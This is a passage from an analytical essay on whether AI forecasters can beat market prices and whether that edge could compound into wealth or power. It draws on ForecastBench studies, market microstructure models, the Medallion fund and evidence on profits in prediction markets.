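Without a market price, the ordinary models did little better than someone who answers 50% to every question. They did much better when given the price, but would have scored higher by just repeating it. The index is a poor measure of change over time. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions got harder, even though their forecasts stayed the same.

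Dominus then tested whether any entrant had beaten the market by more than luck would explain. For each of 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus resampled those questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the entrant's average lead or deficit varied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entrants were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

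Dominus overstates this result by describing it as a failure to beat the price that entrants were shown. The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. An entrant could therefore improve on the price it saw and still lose. On the August leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries scored better than the baseline of repeating the older price, although Dominus did not test whether luck could account for them. The newer price is still a fair benchmark for systems that search the web, since they can look it up.

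Two entrants came close to passing. Cassi's system led the newer price by 0.022 Brier points (uncorrected p = 0.004), and the superforecasters led it by 0.017 (uncorrected p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's reference point since 2024, but less well for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was doing well on the same leaderboard.

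Cassi's lead of 0.022, if real, is large. A forecaster would have the same lead if it knew that contracts priced at 50% had a 65% chance of paying out. But some of the "markets" here are easy to beat by the standards of finance. Metaculus publishes an aggregate of its users' forecasts, with no money at stake, and Manifold has traded mostly in play money. Beating them is evidence of forecasting skill, but only indirect evidence of an edge over professional traders.

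### Information beyond the price

Vaticinus Research (2026) tested whether someone who already knew the market price would gain anything from seeing an AI's forecast, in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. This is an easier test than beating the market, because even a less accurate forecast may contain information that the price doesn't reflect.

Vaticinus, which builds forecasting systems itself, used about 371,000 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026. For each version of each model in each round, it fitted two statistical models to the outcomes, one using only the market price and one using the price and the AI's forecast together. The value of the forecast is the improvement in fit per question:

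$$\Delta LL = \frac{1}{N}\Big[LL(\text{outcomes}\mid \text{price, forecast}) - LL(\text{outcomes}\mid \text{price})\Big]$$

*LL* is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the fitted model assigned a higher probability to the outcomes that occurred, and *N* is the number of questions. Adding a second input always improves the fit a little, even if it is random noise, so Vaticinus subtracted 1/(2*N*), the average improvement a worthless forecast would produce.

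The remaining information that the forecasts added to the market price was about 0.0012 nats per question (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). This figure did not rise between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 generations. Kelly's growth rate for a bettor uses the same unit, so a bettor who combined the forecast with the price as well as possible would gain about 0.0012 in log wealth per bet over one who used the price alone. At that rate, doubling their money from the extra information alone would take nearly 580 independent bets, before fees.

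Vaticinus found a slight decline over time, but this deserves little weight. Recent rounds have few resolved questions, and with 50 questions the subtraction is 0.01 nats, about eight times the final estimate, so a small error in it could create or hide a trend. The finding that the average contribution is tiny is more reliable, because a second method also gave a result close to zero. That method fitted the models on half the questions of the July 2024 round and tested them on the other half.

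By the same measure, 23 superforecasters from that round contributed an average of 0.091 nats each, about 75 times as much as the models. At that rate, a bettor would double their money in about eight bets. This result shows that the measure can detect useful information, but the ratio probably overstates the superforecasters' advantage. It is based on 56 questions, and when Vaticinus scored both groups on those same questions, the confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.004 to 0.177 nats.

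The superforecasters may also have had more recent news than the market price reflected. On almost the same questions, Vaticinus gives the market a Brier score of 0.131, while Dominus, who used the price on the due date, gives it 0.100. The most likely explanation is that Vaticinus used the price from ten days earlier. People forecasting on the due date could then have had newer information than the market did, just from reading the newspaper, while many of the models had no access to news. With the newer price, the superforecasters' lead over the market falls from 0.044 to 0.017 Brier points.

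The main result also covers only ForecastBench's own runs of ordinary models, whereas the systems at the top of the leaderboard search the web and combine several models. Vaticinus looked separately at such outside entries and found an average of 0.0040 nats, more than three times the ordinary models' figure. That would shorten the doubling time to about 170 bets. But the average falls to almost nothing without the single best round, and Vaticinus offers it only as a hint that research adds more than a bigger model does. Cassi's result in Dominus's test is consistent with that hint, and together they are the best evidence on ForecastBench that some AI systems have begun to find things the market has missed.

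An ordinary leaderboard doesn't show how much a system adds to the market price. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model versions that Vaticinus compared, and 14 of the top 15 versions had the price in their prompts. Subtracting the market's score from each model's score doesn't change the order, because the same number is subtracted for every model that answered the same questions, so the top model is still the one that copied the price best. An operator choosing a system for its edge would need to know what it adds to the price, but Vaticinus found that current data are too noisy to rank individual models by that measure.

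The little evidence from outside ForecastBench supports the same conclusion. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024, summarised by Good Judgment, an AI forecaster did only as well as the market. According to its own explanations, this was because it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI had at one point put it below 90%.

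Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives another example of people beating a busy market. On the day before the election, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in the undecided Alaska race. But the superforecasters gained in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan by being more confident in Democrats who then won, and these gains may all reflect a single good judgment about the national mood.

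### Where there is no price to copy

All these tests compare the AI with a public price or a crowd's forecast, and many of the ministry's questions have neither. For example, there is no busy market on whether a particular general will refuse an order or a small neighbour will default on one loan. On such questions the system competes with the analysts other governments employ, so it could give its operator an edge even if it were only as good as a superforecaster. Vaticinus limits its conclusion to questions with a good market price.

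AI forecasts can also be much cheaper and faster than human ones. Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast about respiratory infections that took an AI system five minutes and cost eight dollars. The system gave a probability of 7%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A ministry could afford to run an AI forecast on each of its foreign borrowers every morning. An operator might therefore know more than its rivals because it asks more questions, even if each forecast is no better than theirs would have been.

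The lack of a market price is also a reason for caution, because ordinary models did so badly on ForecastBench without one. The scaffolded systems may do much better, but their developers don't publish what their prompts contain, so outsiders can't tell how much of their accuracy depends on seeing a market price. Good results on ordinary questions also don't guarantee good results on strange ones. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did markedly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that both human and machine forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so one such miss proves little, but Alexander lists many others.

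### How much better forecasts could get

The premise may depend more on future systems than on current ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software. They argue that such events are partly random, which leaves a lot of error that no forecaster could avoid, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

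The argument needs both parts to be true, and older research mostly supports the first. Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with detailed data on the users, the content and past successes, their best models explained less than half of the variation. In the Fragile Families Challenge (results published in 2020), 160 teams used thousands of facts collected from children's birth to age nine to predict how the children and their households would be doing when the children were fifteen. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and much less for outcomes such as eviction. These entries predicted only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

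These are limits on what anyone could predict from a given dataset with the methods of the time. A forecasting system that searches for new evidence doesn't face quite the same limit, and neither study compared its models with the best human forecasters. AI has since caught up with such forecasters on questions about world events, but the maximum achievable accuracy could still be only slightly higher than theirs.

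Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's view that AI will level off near the human standard. A 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues, perhaps because the models had already captured most of what anyone could know. Scott Alexander replies that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even. In the football data, market prices improved on the Brier score of a 50% guess by about 0.04. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professional forecasters improve on such a guess by 0.13.

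So world events are more predictable than football, but that doesn't show how much a machine could improve on existing forecasts. Reeves and his co-authors had also anticipated the point about even teams and repeated the analysis on lopsided matches, where the markets again had only a small advantage.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people at about 70%. To guess how much better, he uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, on which an average person gets 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach 56. An analogy with chess, where programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion, gives 85. He says that these scores are guesses by analogy, and neither is based on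 a measurement of the actual limit.

He then translates the scores into probabilities. When a market of good forecasters gives a 50% chance to events that later happen, the AI that scores 56 would give them 54% on average, and the one that scores 85 would give them 62%.

Those gains are bigger than they look. Suppose half of the events priced at 50% happen and the AI is calibrated. If it averages 54% on the ones that happen, it must average 46% on the ones that don't. Its individual forecasts must then typically lie about 14 points above or below 50%. Its Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's, and a bettor using Kelly's rule could double their money about every 17 bets if the price stayed at 50%. By the same arithmetic, the AI that averages 62% beats the market's Brier score by 0.06. So even if AI forecasting can't get far above human skill, an operator who bets often could still have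 a valuable edge.

In July 2026 Alexander expected to have a good idea by July 2027 of whether AI was levelling off, and a decisive answer by July 2028. In the tournament results so far, bots have climbed from 20 points behind the Pros to almost level, which is consistent with either levelling off now or going on to overtake them.

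## Whether better forecasts make one trader permanently richer

Suppose the ministry's system does find things that market prices don't yet reflect, and the ministry opens a trading desk to use them. Kelly's growth formula applies only if the desk's own trades don't move the price, which is a fair assumption for a bet of a hundred euros but not for one of a hundred million. The formula therefore can't show that the ministry would keep doubling its money until it owned everything.

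### Why there is always something left to find

The ministry can profit from better forecasts only if prices don't already contain everything anybody knows. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed why prices can't contain all of it when research costs money. If the price revealed everything researchers had found, traders could read it off the price for free, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any research, the price would reveal nothing, and the first trader to do some could make a lot of money, so traders would start paying for research again.

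In their model, each trader decides whether to pay for a forecast of what a share will return or just to watch the price. The price rises when informed traders buy, but it also moves for unrelated reasons, so the watchers can't tell exactly what the informed traders know. Each extra informed trader makes the price more revealing and leaves less profit for the others. Traders keep buying forecasts until the forecasts are only just worth their cost, and at that point

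$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

The left side is the part of the informed traders' knowledge that the price does not reflect. On the right, *c* is the cost of a forecast, *a* is how strongly traders dislike risk, and *n* is the quality of the forecast, measured as the variance it explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. When the cost is small, halving it roughly halves the part the price does not reflect.

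A good forecaster can expect to find some mispriced assets, but in this model the traders who pay for forecasts end up no better off than those who don't, because the cost of the forecasts uses up the gain. This result depends on everyone being able to buy the same forecasts at the same price. An operator can keep the gain beyond its costs only if competitors can't buy its system or rent a similar one.

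The cost of research is already falling. *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, estimates that analysing all the large American firms in the S&P 500 index with AI costs $10,000 or more. Human experts would need at least 1,000 hours, which at $100 an hour would cost at least $100,000. If many traders make that saving, the Grossman–Stiglitz model predicts that prices will reveal more of what informed traders know. It also predicts very little trading, since people with nearly identical beliefs have little reason to trade with one another.

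### Why more capital stops helping

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied the case the ministry hopes for, in which only one trader has the information. In his model, the informed trader learns what an asset is really worth and places an order. At the same time, other people, whom Kyle calls noise traders, place orders for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers, who compete to fill the orders, then see the total and set the price at their best estimate of the value. They can't tell who placed which order, but they know that heavy buying may come from someone with good news, so they raise the price when they see it.

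Suppose a share trades at €100, and the market makers' uncertainty about its true value has a standard deviation of €10. The noise traders' net order is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. In Kyle's equilibrium, each share bought raises the price by

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{uncertainty about value}}{2\times\text{noise trading}} = \frac{10}{2\times 10{,}000} = €0.0005$$

An order for 1,000 shares therefore raises the price by 50 cents. If the ministry knows that the share is really worth €110, it can expect these results:

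| Shares bought | Average price paid | Money needed | Expected profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | €102.50 | €512,500 | €37,500 | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | €105.00 | €1,050,000 | €50,000 | 4.8% |
| 15,000 | €107.50 | €1,612,500 | €37,500 | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | €110.00 | €2,200,000 | €0 | 0% |

Increasing the order from 5,000 to 10,000 shares roughly doubles the money needed but raises the profit by only a third. Beyond 10,000 shares the profit falls, because the higher price applies to every share in the order. A ministry with €100 million therefore can't make more profit in this market than a trader with €1.05 million.

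If the trader chooses the order size that maximizes expected profit, the price moves on average halfway to the true value. Kyle showed that after one round of trading, the price reflects half of the trader's private information, measured by variance. The trader can double the expected profit by splitting the order into many small ones over the day, but by the close the price reflects all of that information.

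The informed trader's expected profit from one round, averaged over good and bad news, is half the noise trading multiplied by the uncertainty that the trader can resolve. The formula doesn't include the trader's capital. If the ministry's edge doubles and the market makers know it, the ministry earns twice as much, but each share it buys moves the price twice as far. It would earn even more if the market makers underestimated its system, because they would then raise the price too little. So an operator has a reason to hide the accuracy of its forecasts as well as their content.

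### The Medallion fund

The best evidence that an edge can last for decades comes from Medallion, the main fund of Renaissance Technologies. The firm's founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, hired mathematicians, astrophysicists and codebreakers to look for patterns in data that predicted price changes. *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) reports that the fund returned almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 through 2023. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* gives an average of 66% a year before fees for 1988 to 2018, with no losing years.

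Luck does not plausibly explain this record. Even if funds made a profit by luck in three years out of four, only about one in 7,500 would have 31 profitable years in a row, and hardly any of those would average a 66% annual return.

Yet Simons stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors altogether in 2005, leaving only employees. He also paid out the profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion, because he believed its methods would stop working if it grew too large. The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry* explains that Medallion trades on short-term price signals. Prices are most inaccurate over short periods, but a fund can trade only limited amounts on such signals.

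Medallion made a small group of people very rich for a very long time, but the limit on its size stopped its profits from compounding in the fund. If $10 billion had compounded at 40% a year after fees for the 18 years after 2005, it would have grown to more than $4 trillion. A fund that stays at $10 billion and pays out its profits at that rate produces $4 billion a year, or $72 billion over 18 years. The total is about $120 billion at the rate before fees, which is the better measure for people who own both the fund and the firm.

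Rivals didn't cause this by catching up. Oster and Burton report that many competitors tried and failed to reproduce Medallion's results. The Economist's account of an early problem at Renaissance suggests how difficult that would have been. The team struggled for months to make money from shares, until a young programmer noticed that a colleague had typed in a fixed value for the S&P 500 instead of having the program look up the current one. The error was in one line out of half a million, so a rival who stole almost the whole program might still have had no edge.

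Renaissance itself couldn't easily extend Medallion's edge to its other funds. Its public funds trade over longer periods and can therefore hold more money, but in 2020 they had double-digit losses while Medallion gained 76%. Taub (2025), in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, reports that one of them was up only 2.34% for the year even after gaining 12.65% in a month. The firm had the talent, data and money to manage more, so it probably lacked suitable opportunities.

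### What happens when rivals know about an edge

Medallion's methods are secret, but *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) provides the standard measurement for edges that became public. It tracked the later performance of 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Between the end of the original data and publication, the returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower than in the original studies. After publication, they were 58% lower than in the original studies.

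The first drop mostly measures how far the original findings were flukes, since few traders could have known about them yet. The further 32 points are a rough estimate of how much traders reduced the returns after reading the papers. More than 40% of the original return survived publication. The surviving returns were larger for predictors that work mainly in risky or thinly traded shares, where exploiting them is expensive. This fits the Grossman–Stiglitz model, in which traders stop correcting prices once doing so is no longer profitable.

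Speed is a different kind of advantage because few traders can match it, even though everyone knows about it. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied messages to the London Stock Exchange. These included failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out, so they could see both who won and who lost when several firms raced to trade at an outdated price. A typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and each large company's shares had about one race a minute. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

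This business is concentrated, but the gains are small. The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price change. The researchers estimated the total at around $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, roughly what Medallion alone has been earning. Even that overstates what a faster trader could gain, because fees, the gap between buying and selling prices and the risk of disputes can cancel the benefit, as a high-frequency trader who reads Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

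### Rothschild and the news of Waterloo

The most famous story about a fortune made from advance knowledge is mostly false. In the usual version, the London banker Nathan Rothschild learned of Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in June 1815 before the British government did, sold government bonds to make other traders think Britain had lost, and made a vast fortune by buying the bonds back when panic selling had driven prices to their lowest.

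The historian Brian Cathcart, in *The News from Waterloo* (2015), traced the legend to a pamphlet published in 1846, three decades after the battle. Its author, Georges Dairnvaell, was a French antisemite who signed himself "Satan". He claimed that Rothschild had watched the battle, but Rothschild was in London at the time. The Nazis later made a propaganda film based on the story.

The Rothschild family's archive contains one relevant letter, which an employee, John Roworth, wrote to Nathan that summer. Roworth said he had heard that Nathan had "done well by the early information" about the victory. That is second-hand, but it is good evidence that Nathan got the news early and reasonable evidence that he made some money from it. It doesn't support the fake panic or the vast fortune. Niall Ferguson argued in *The World's Banker* (1998) that the sudden peace put the Rothschilds in difficulty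 because they had bought gold for a long war.

Other people in London were reporting the victory on 21 June, before the official despatch arrived that night, so Rothschild's lead was probably a matter of hours. The claim that Waterloo proves foreknowledge can give someone control of a country relies on a story Dairnvaell invented.

### AI forecasters in the stock market

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported FutureSearch's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%. On 5 August 2025, the company's AI forecast the revenue, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every S&P 500 company through 2035. FutureSearch used these forecasts to estimate what each company was worth. It then built a paper portfolio of hypothetical trades, betting on the most undervalued company in each industry and against the bottom half. The portfolio contained 51 bets on companies and 231 against.

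By 10 August 2026, the portfolio had gained 27.5% and the S&P 500 had gained 23.5%, according to FutureSearch (2026). The AI's choices look sensible both in the stocks it bought, which rose 39.8%, and in those it bet against, which rose 12.3%. The bets against stocks lost money, but those stocks rose much less than the index. However, the portfolio was a little more volatile than the index, and its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) was slightly worse, at 1.45 against 1.51.

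The company's better argument is that the portfolio moved only about half as much as the market. After adjusting for this, FutureSearch calculates an alpha (the return that the market's rise doesn't explain) of 10.9% a year. In May it had reported an alpha of 21% and a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. If it calculated both alphas the same way, the portfolio's apparent skill fell by about half in three months. The figures also leave out trading fees, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against, which could be considerable with 231 such bets.

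A simple test shows how little one year can prove. To judge whether an alpha is more than luck, an analyst divides it by the volatility that the market doesn't explain, σ, and multiplies by the square root of the number of years, *T*:

$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\sqrt{T}$$

For FutureSearch's portfolio, σ is about 13%, so *t* is about 0.85. A portfolio chosen without skill would do at least that well in about one year out of five. If twenty unskilled companies each ran such a portfolio, at least one would almost certainly have a result this good to advertise. At the same alpha and volatility, FutureSearch would need about five and a half years to reach a *t* of 2, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously.

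By then the record would describe a system that nobody uses any more. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, conceded that the portfolio mainly shows how good one method was ten months earlier. A more convincing record would contain hundreds of unrelated real-money bets within a year or so, with results reported after all costs. The company would have to publish each forecast before the outcome, as FutureSearch did here, and report every portfolio it started, including the failures.

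Tests on old data can cover decades at once, but they compare the AI with traders who didn't have it. Stanford's business school describes an "AI analyst" that adjusted fund managers' past portfolios from 1990 to 2020 and beat 93% of the managers. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter, and the AI's changes added $17.1 million. A fund that used it today would be trading against others with similar tools, and probably against some that had read the study.

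Short competitions give mixed results. Astral Codex Ten reports that a bot from Preseen beat every human in a Metaculus tournament on finance. In the same series' tournament for the third quarter of 2026, FutureSearch (2026) lists a human in first place, ahead of its own system. The company also reports that its system had an error score of 0.116 on 2,386 questions about recent events, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 5, an ordinary commercial model that anyone can rent. This small difference suggests that buying a specialised forecaster gives an operator little advantage over rivals with a good general model.

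Public evidence may miss the best systems. Schwarz says that hedge funds have hired superforecasters for years, that he doesn't know whether this has made them money, and that outsiders probably wouldn't find out if it had. He also says that most trading profits come from things other than better forecasts, such as reacting first to news. A fund could therefore have a forecasting edge today without anyone noticing. But it could hardly hide an edge that let it buy much of the economy, because its purchases would move prices and someone would have to own the assets.

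### From trading profits to power

Simons, the most successful trader of his time, was worth $31.8 billion when he died in 2024, which made him the 49th-richest person in the world. He and his wife had given more than $109 million to Democratic candidates and committees since 2015. Robert Mercer, who became co-chief executive of Renaissance after Simons, was a major donor to Republicans and to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. This money may have bought a good deal of influence, but profits from the same trading edge funded both sides of an election, a division that would not arise if the operator had a single owner.

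Traders have occasionally beaten governments. In September 1992, George Soros's fund made about $1 billion by betting that Britain could not maintain the pound's exchange rate. Britain stopped defending the rate, but many others were selling pounds too, and Soros gained no say over what the British government did next. No modern trading firm has used its profits to build an army, and any that tried would face opposition from states that already have armies.

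The ministry is in a different position because it belongs to a state. An income like Medallion's, $4 billion to $7 billion a year, would add little to a major power's military budget. It could matter more inside the country, where a ruler with a secret trading income could pay police and supporters without asking parliament for taxes. The danger comes from combining that income with the authority the ruler already has.

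### Thousands of markets at once

The limit in Kyle's model applies to each market separately, so an operator could get around it by trading in many markets. In the example, the ministry could use only €1.05 million to earn €50,000. With a similar edge in 10,000 unrelated markets, it could use €10.5 billion and earn €500 million each time. Extra capital would then increase profits again, and an operator that already had €10 billion could trade in nearly all of those markets from the start, while a poorer rival could afford to trade in only a few.

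New information also arrives all the time. One Astral Codex Ten reader expected the first firm with a superhuman forecaster to take the easy profits until other firms had one too. Another replied that new opportunities would keep appearing every second. If so, a firm with a small lead might win most of them, as the six fastest firms do in London.

This is the best case that AI will be different, and Medallion is a partial test of it. The fund already used computers to trade stocks, bonds and commodities on many signals, and Simons still kept it to about $10 billion. But its signals were short-term, and an AI that was good at judging companies years ahead could buy slowly and hold far more. Renaissance's public funds show that this is hard, but they don't show that a much better forecaster would fail. The AI's operator would have to wait years to learn whether its forecasts were right. Many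 of its bets would also depend on the same few things, such as interest rates or a war, so it would have far fewer independent bets than the number of markets it traded in.

If it succeeded anyway, and took ten times as much from the world's stock markets as all the speed traders together, it would collect $50 billion a year. After twenty years it would have $1 trillion, about a quarter of what Microsoft was worth in August 2025. A private owner with that much money could do serious damage to a democracy, but would still be one of several very rich players.

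The operator might do better by using its forecasts outside the financial markets. If its system forecasts a shortage of computer chips, the operator can build a chip factory instead of buying shares in chipmakers. As in Hirshleifer's example of investing for the harvest, this can create new wealth, and the profit doesn't depend on noise traders losing money. The operator must still be able to build and run the factory, though, and its competitors may be better at that.

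## Who profits in prediction markets, and what the prices tell everyone else

Prediction markets would let the ministry profit almost directly from its forecasts. If its system gives the neighbour's opposition a 70% chance of winning and the market price implies 50%, the ministry can buy contracts on the opposition without having to work out what the election will do to a currency. But its buying pushes up a price that anyone can see, including the neighbour's government. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) puts trading in prediction markets at nearly $64 billion in 2025 and on pace for $325 billion in 2026.

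### From a price to a probability

A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from May 2025, when Kalshi traders were betting on whether American prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract 72 cents. Somebody who put the chance at 40% could expect to make 8 cents on each Yes, less a fee of about 1.5 cents. Somebody who put it at 20% could expect to make the same on each No. Anyone whose estimate lay between 28% and 32% had no reason to buy either, so the market's probability was about 30%.

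Sellers were offering only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts at 32 cents, and $3,336 worth at 33 cents. If the figure had been above 0.3% and a trader had seen it early, the trader could have bought all of these contracts for about $3,370, and the next buyer would have had to pay more. By continuing to buy, the trader would have pushed the price further towards the contracts' correct value.

The price can differ from what traders believe on average. Bürgi and colleagues describe a simple model in which everybody bets all their money on the side they prefer. In that model, a price of 32 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 10% to 54%. If traders instead size their bets as Kelly recommended, and their beliefs are spread evenly around the average, the price matches that average.

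Prices have been more accurate than the first model would suggest. Bürgi and colleagues checked about 314,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that they matched how often events happened fairly well, especially as markets neared their close. The exception was contracts priced at 10 cents or less. Their buyers lost over 60% of their money on average, so a price of 5 cents meant a chance well below 5%.

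A market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl shows how private knowledge gets into a price. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bought No, and the price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) tell this story and analyse 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*. Trades moved prices more in markets about one person or company than in markets about things like inflation or share indices. Almost all of that movement was permanent, which suggests the buyers had private information.

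### Who makes the money

For *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) obtained anonymous account data from Kalshi's election markets covering the month before the 2024 American election.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
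| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Only the busiest group of traders made money, earning 1.5 cents per dollar traded. This probably overstates the value of experience, because the result of one election affects every row of the table. On the main presidential contracts, people who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris, while the busiest traders put 64% on Trump, so the table might have looked quite different if Harris had won.

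Profits on Polymarket are also concentrated. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the profits (*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, 2026). About 40% of users made a profit, according to an interview with three of the researchers (*Predictably Unprofitable*, Investments & Wealth Review, 2026).

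These figures are weaker evidence of superior forecasting than they seem. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts supply 79.2% of the money. If a few people stake most of the money, a few people will collect most of the winnings, even if everyone picks sides by tossing a coin.

A better test is whether the same people keep winning. Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance persists only modestly, and they warn that even this may reflect which accounts remain in the sample. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte 2026) summarises a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues that classed 3.1% of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025 as skilled. When the researchers tested these skilled accounts on other data, 44% still qualified. That is far more than 3.1%, so some traders probably have a real edge, but more than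 half of the accounts first classed as skilled did not qualify again.

Some of the profit comes from how people trade rather than from forecasting particular events. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept whatever price is available. Bartlett and O'Hara show that in Kalshi markets about one person or company, traders who post offers make an average of 1.91 cents per contract, even though some of the people accepting them are better informed. They profit because other customers pay too much for Yes, and those customers' losses more than cover what the informed traders take. A patient trader can therefore profit just by knowing that the public is too optimistic.

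### From $35 to $2 million

In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten the most striking profit yet attributed to an AI forecaster. The founder of an AI forecasting company had told him that its system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the founder, but this is one person's account of his own success, and people who lost money are less likely to talk about it.

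Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings. A bettor who knows that contracts priced at 50 cents have a 60% chance of paying out needs about 34 bets to double their money, or about 540 for all 16 doublings. An AI that bets on hundreds of markets a week could place that many bets in a month or two.

The difficulty is the size of the last bets. Under Kelly's rule, this bettor stakes a fifth of their capital each time, so their bets grow from $7 to $400,000. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, all traders together put only $8,982 into the median Kalshi contract. Kalshi has grown a great deal since then, but few of its markets could have absorbed a $400,000 bet without a large change in price.

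Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat the feat over the next seven months and reach $200 billion. The founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs were also starting to compete for what was left. If the account is true, it is good evidence that an AI can have a valuable edge. It is also evidence that the size of the market and new rivals can stop the winnings from growing within a year, while they are still fairly small.

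### Betting on secrets

Other traders seem to have profited from secrets. Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, took part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors accuse him of using classified information to bet on Maduro's fall. He allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). He asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 7 December 2026 he was still due to stand trial in New York (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

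In May 2026, CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* reported one firm's finding that a group of accounts had won 98% of their bets on the Iran war. That is hard to explain by luck, unless the firm chose the accounts because they kept winning. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* mentions suspicions about bets on the Nobel Peace Prize, presidential pardons and the weather. Its analysis of all settled Polymarket markets found signs of inside information, especially in markets about military activity.

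Regulators and exchanges responded during 2026. In February, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees Kalshi, issued its first advisory on insider trading in prediction markets. Kalshi penalised a political candidate who had bet on his own race and a media employee who had traded on unpublished material. After Van Dyke's arrest, Polymarket said it was increasing its monitoring (ABC News, *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*, 2026). By August it had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department.

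If the charges are true, Van Dyke needed no skill at forecasting. An insider knows one thing almost for certain, usually for a few days, and needs another secret to profit again. A good forecaster can keep betting, with a small advantage over the market on thousands of questions. Rules against insider trading do little to restrain an operator whose system works from public information.

Trading on secrets seems to be the smaller source of profit. Bartlett and O'Hara cite an estimate by Mitts and Ofir of about $143 million in suspicious profits on Polymarket and Kalshi. That is around 0.2% of the $67 billion of trading that Akey and colleagues studied, though the two samples don't match exactly. Akey and colleagues also concluded that insider trading probably doesn't explain the results of the most successful accounts.

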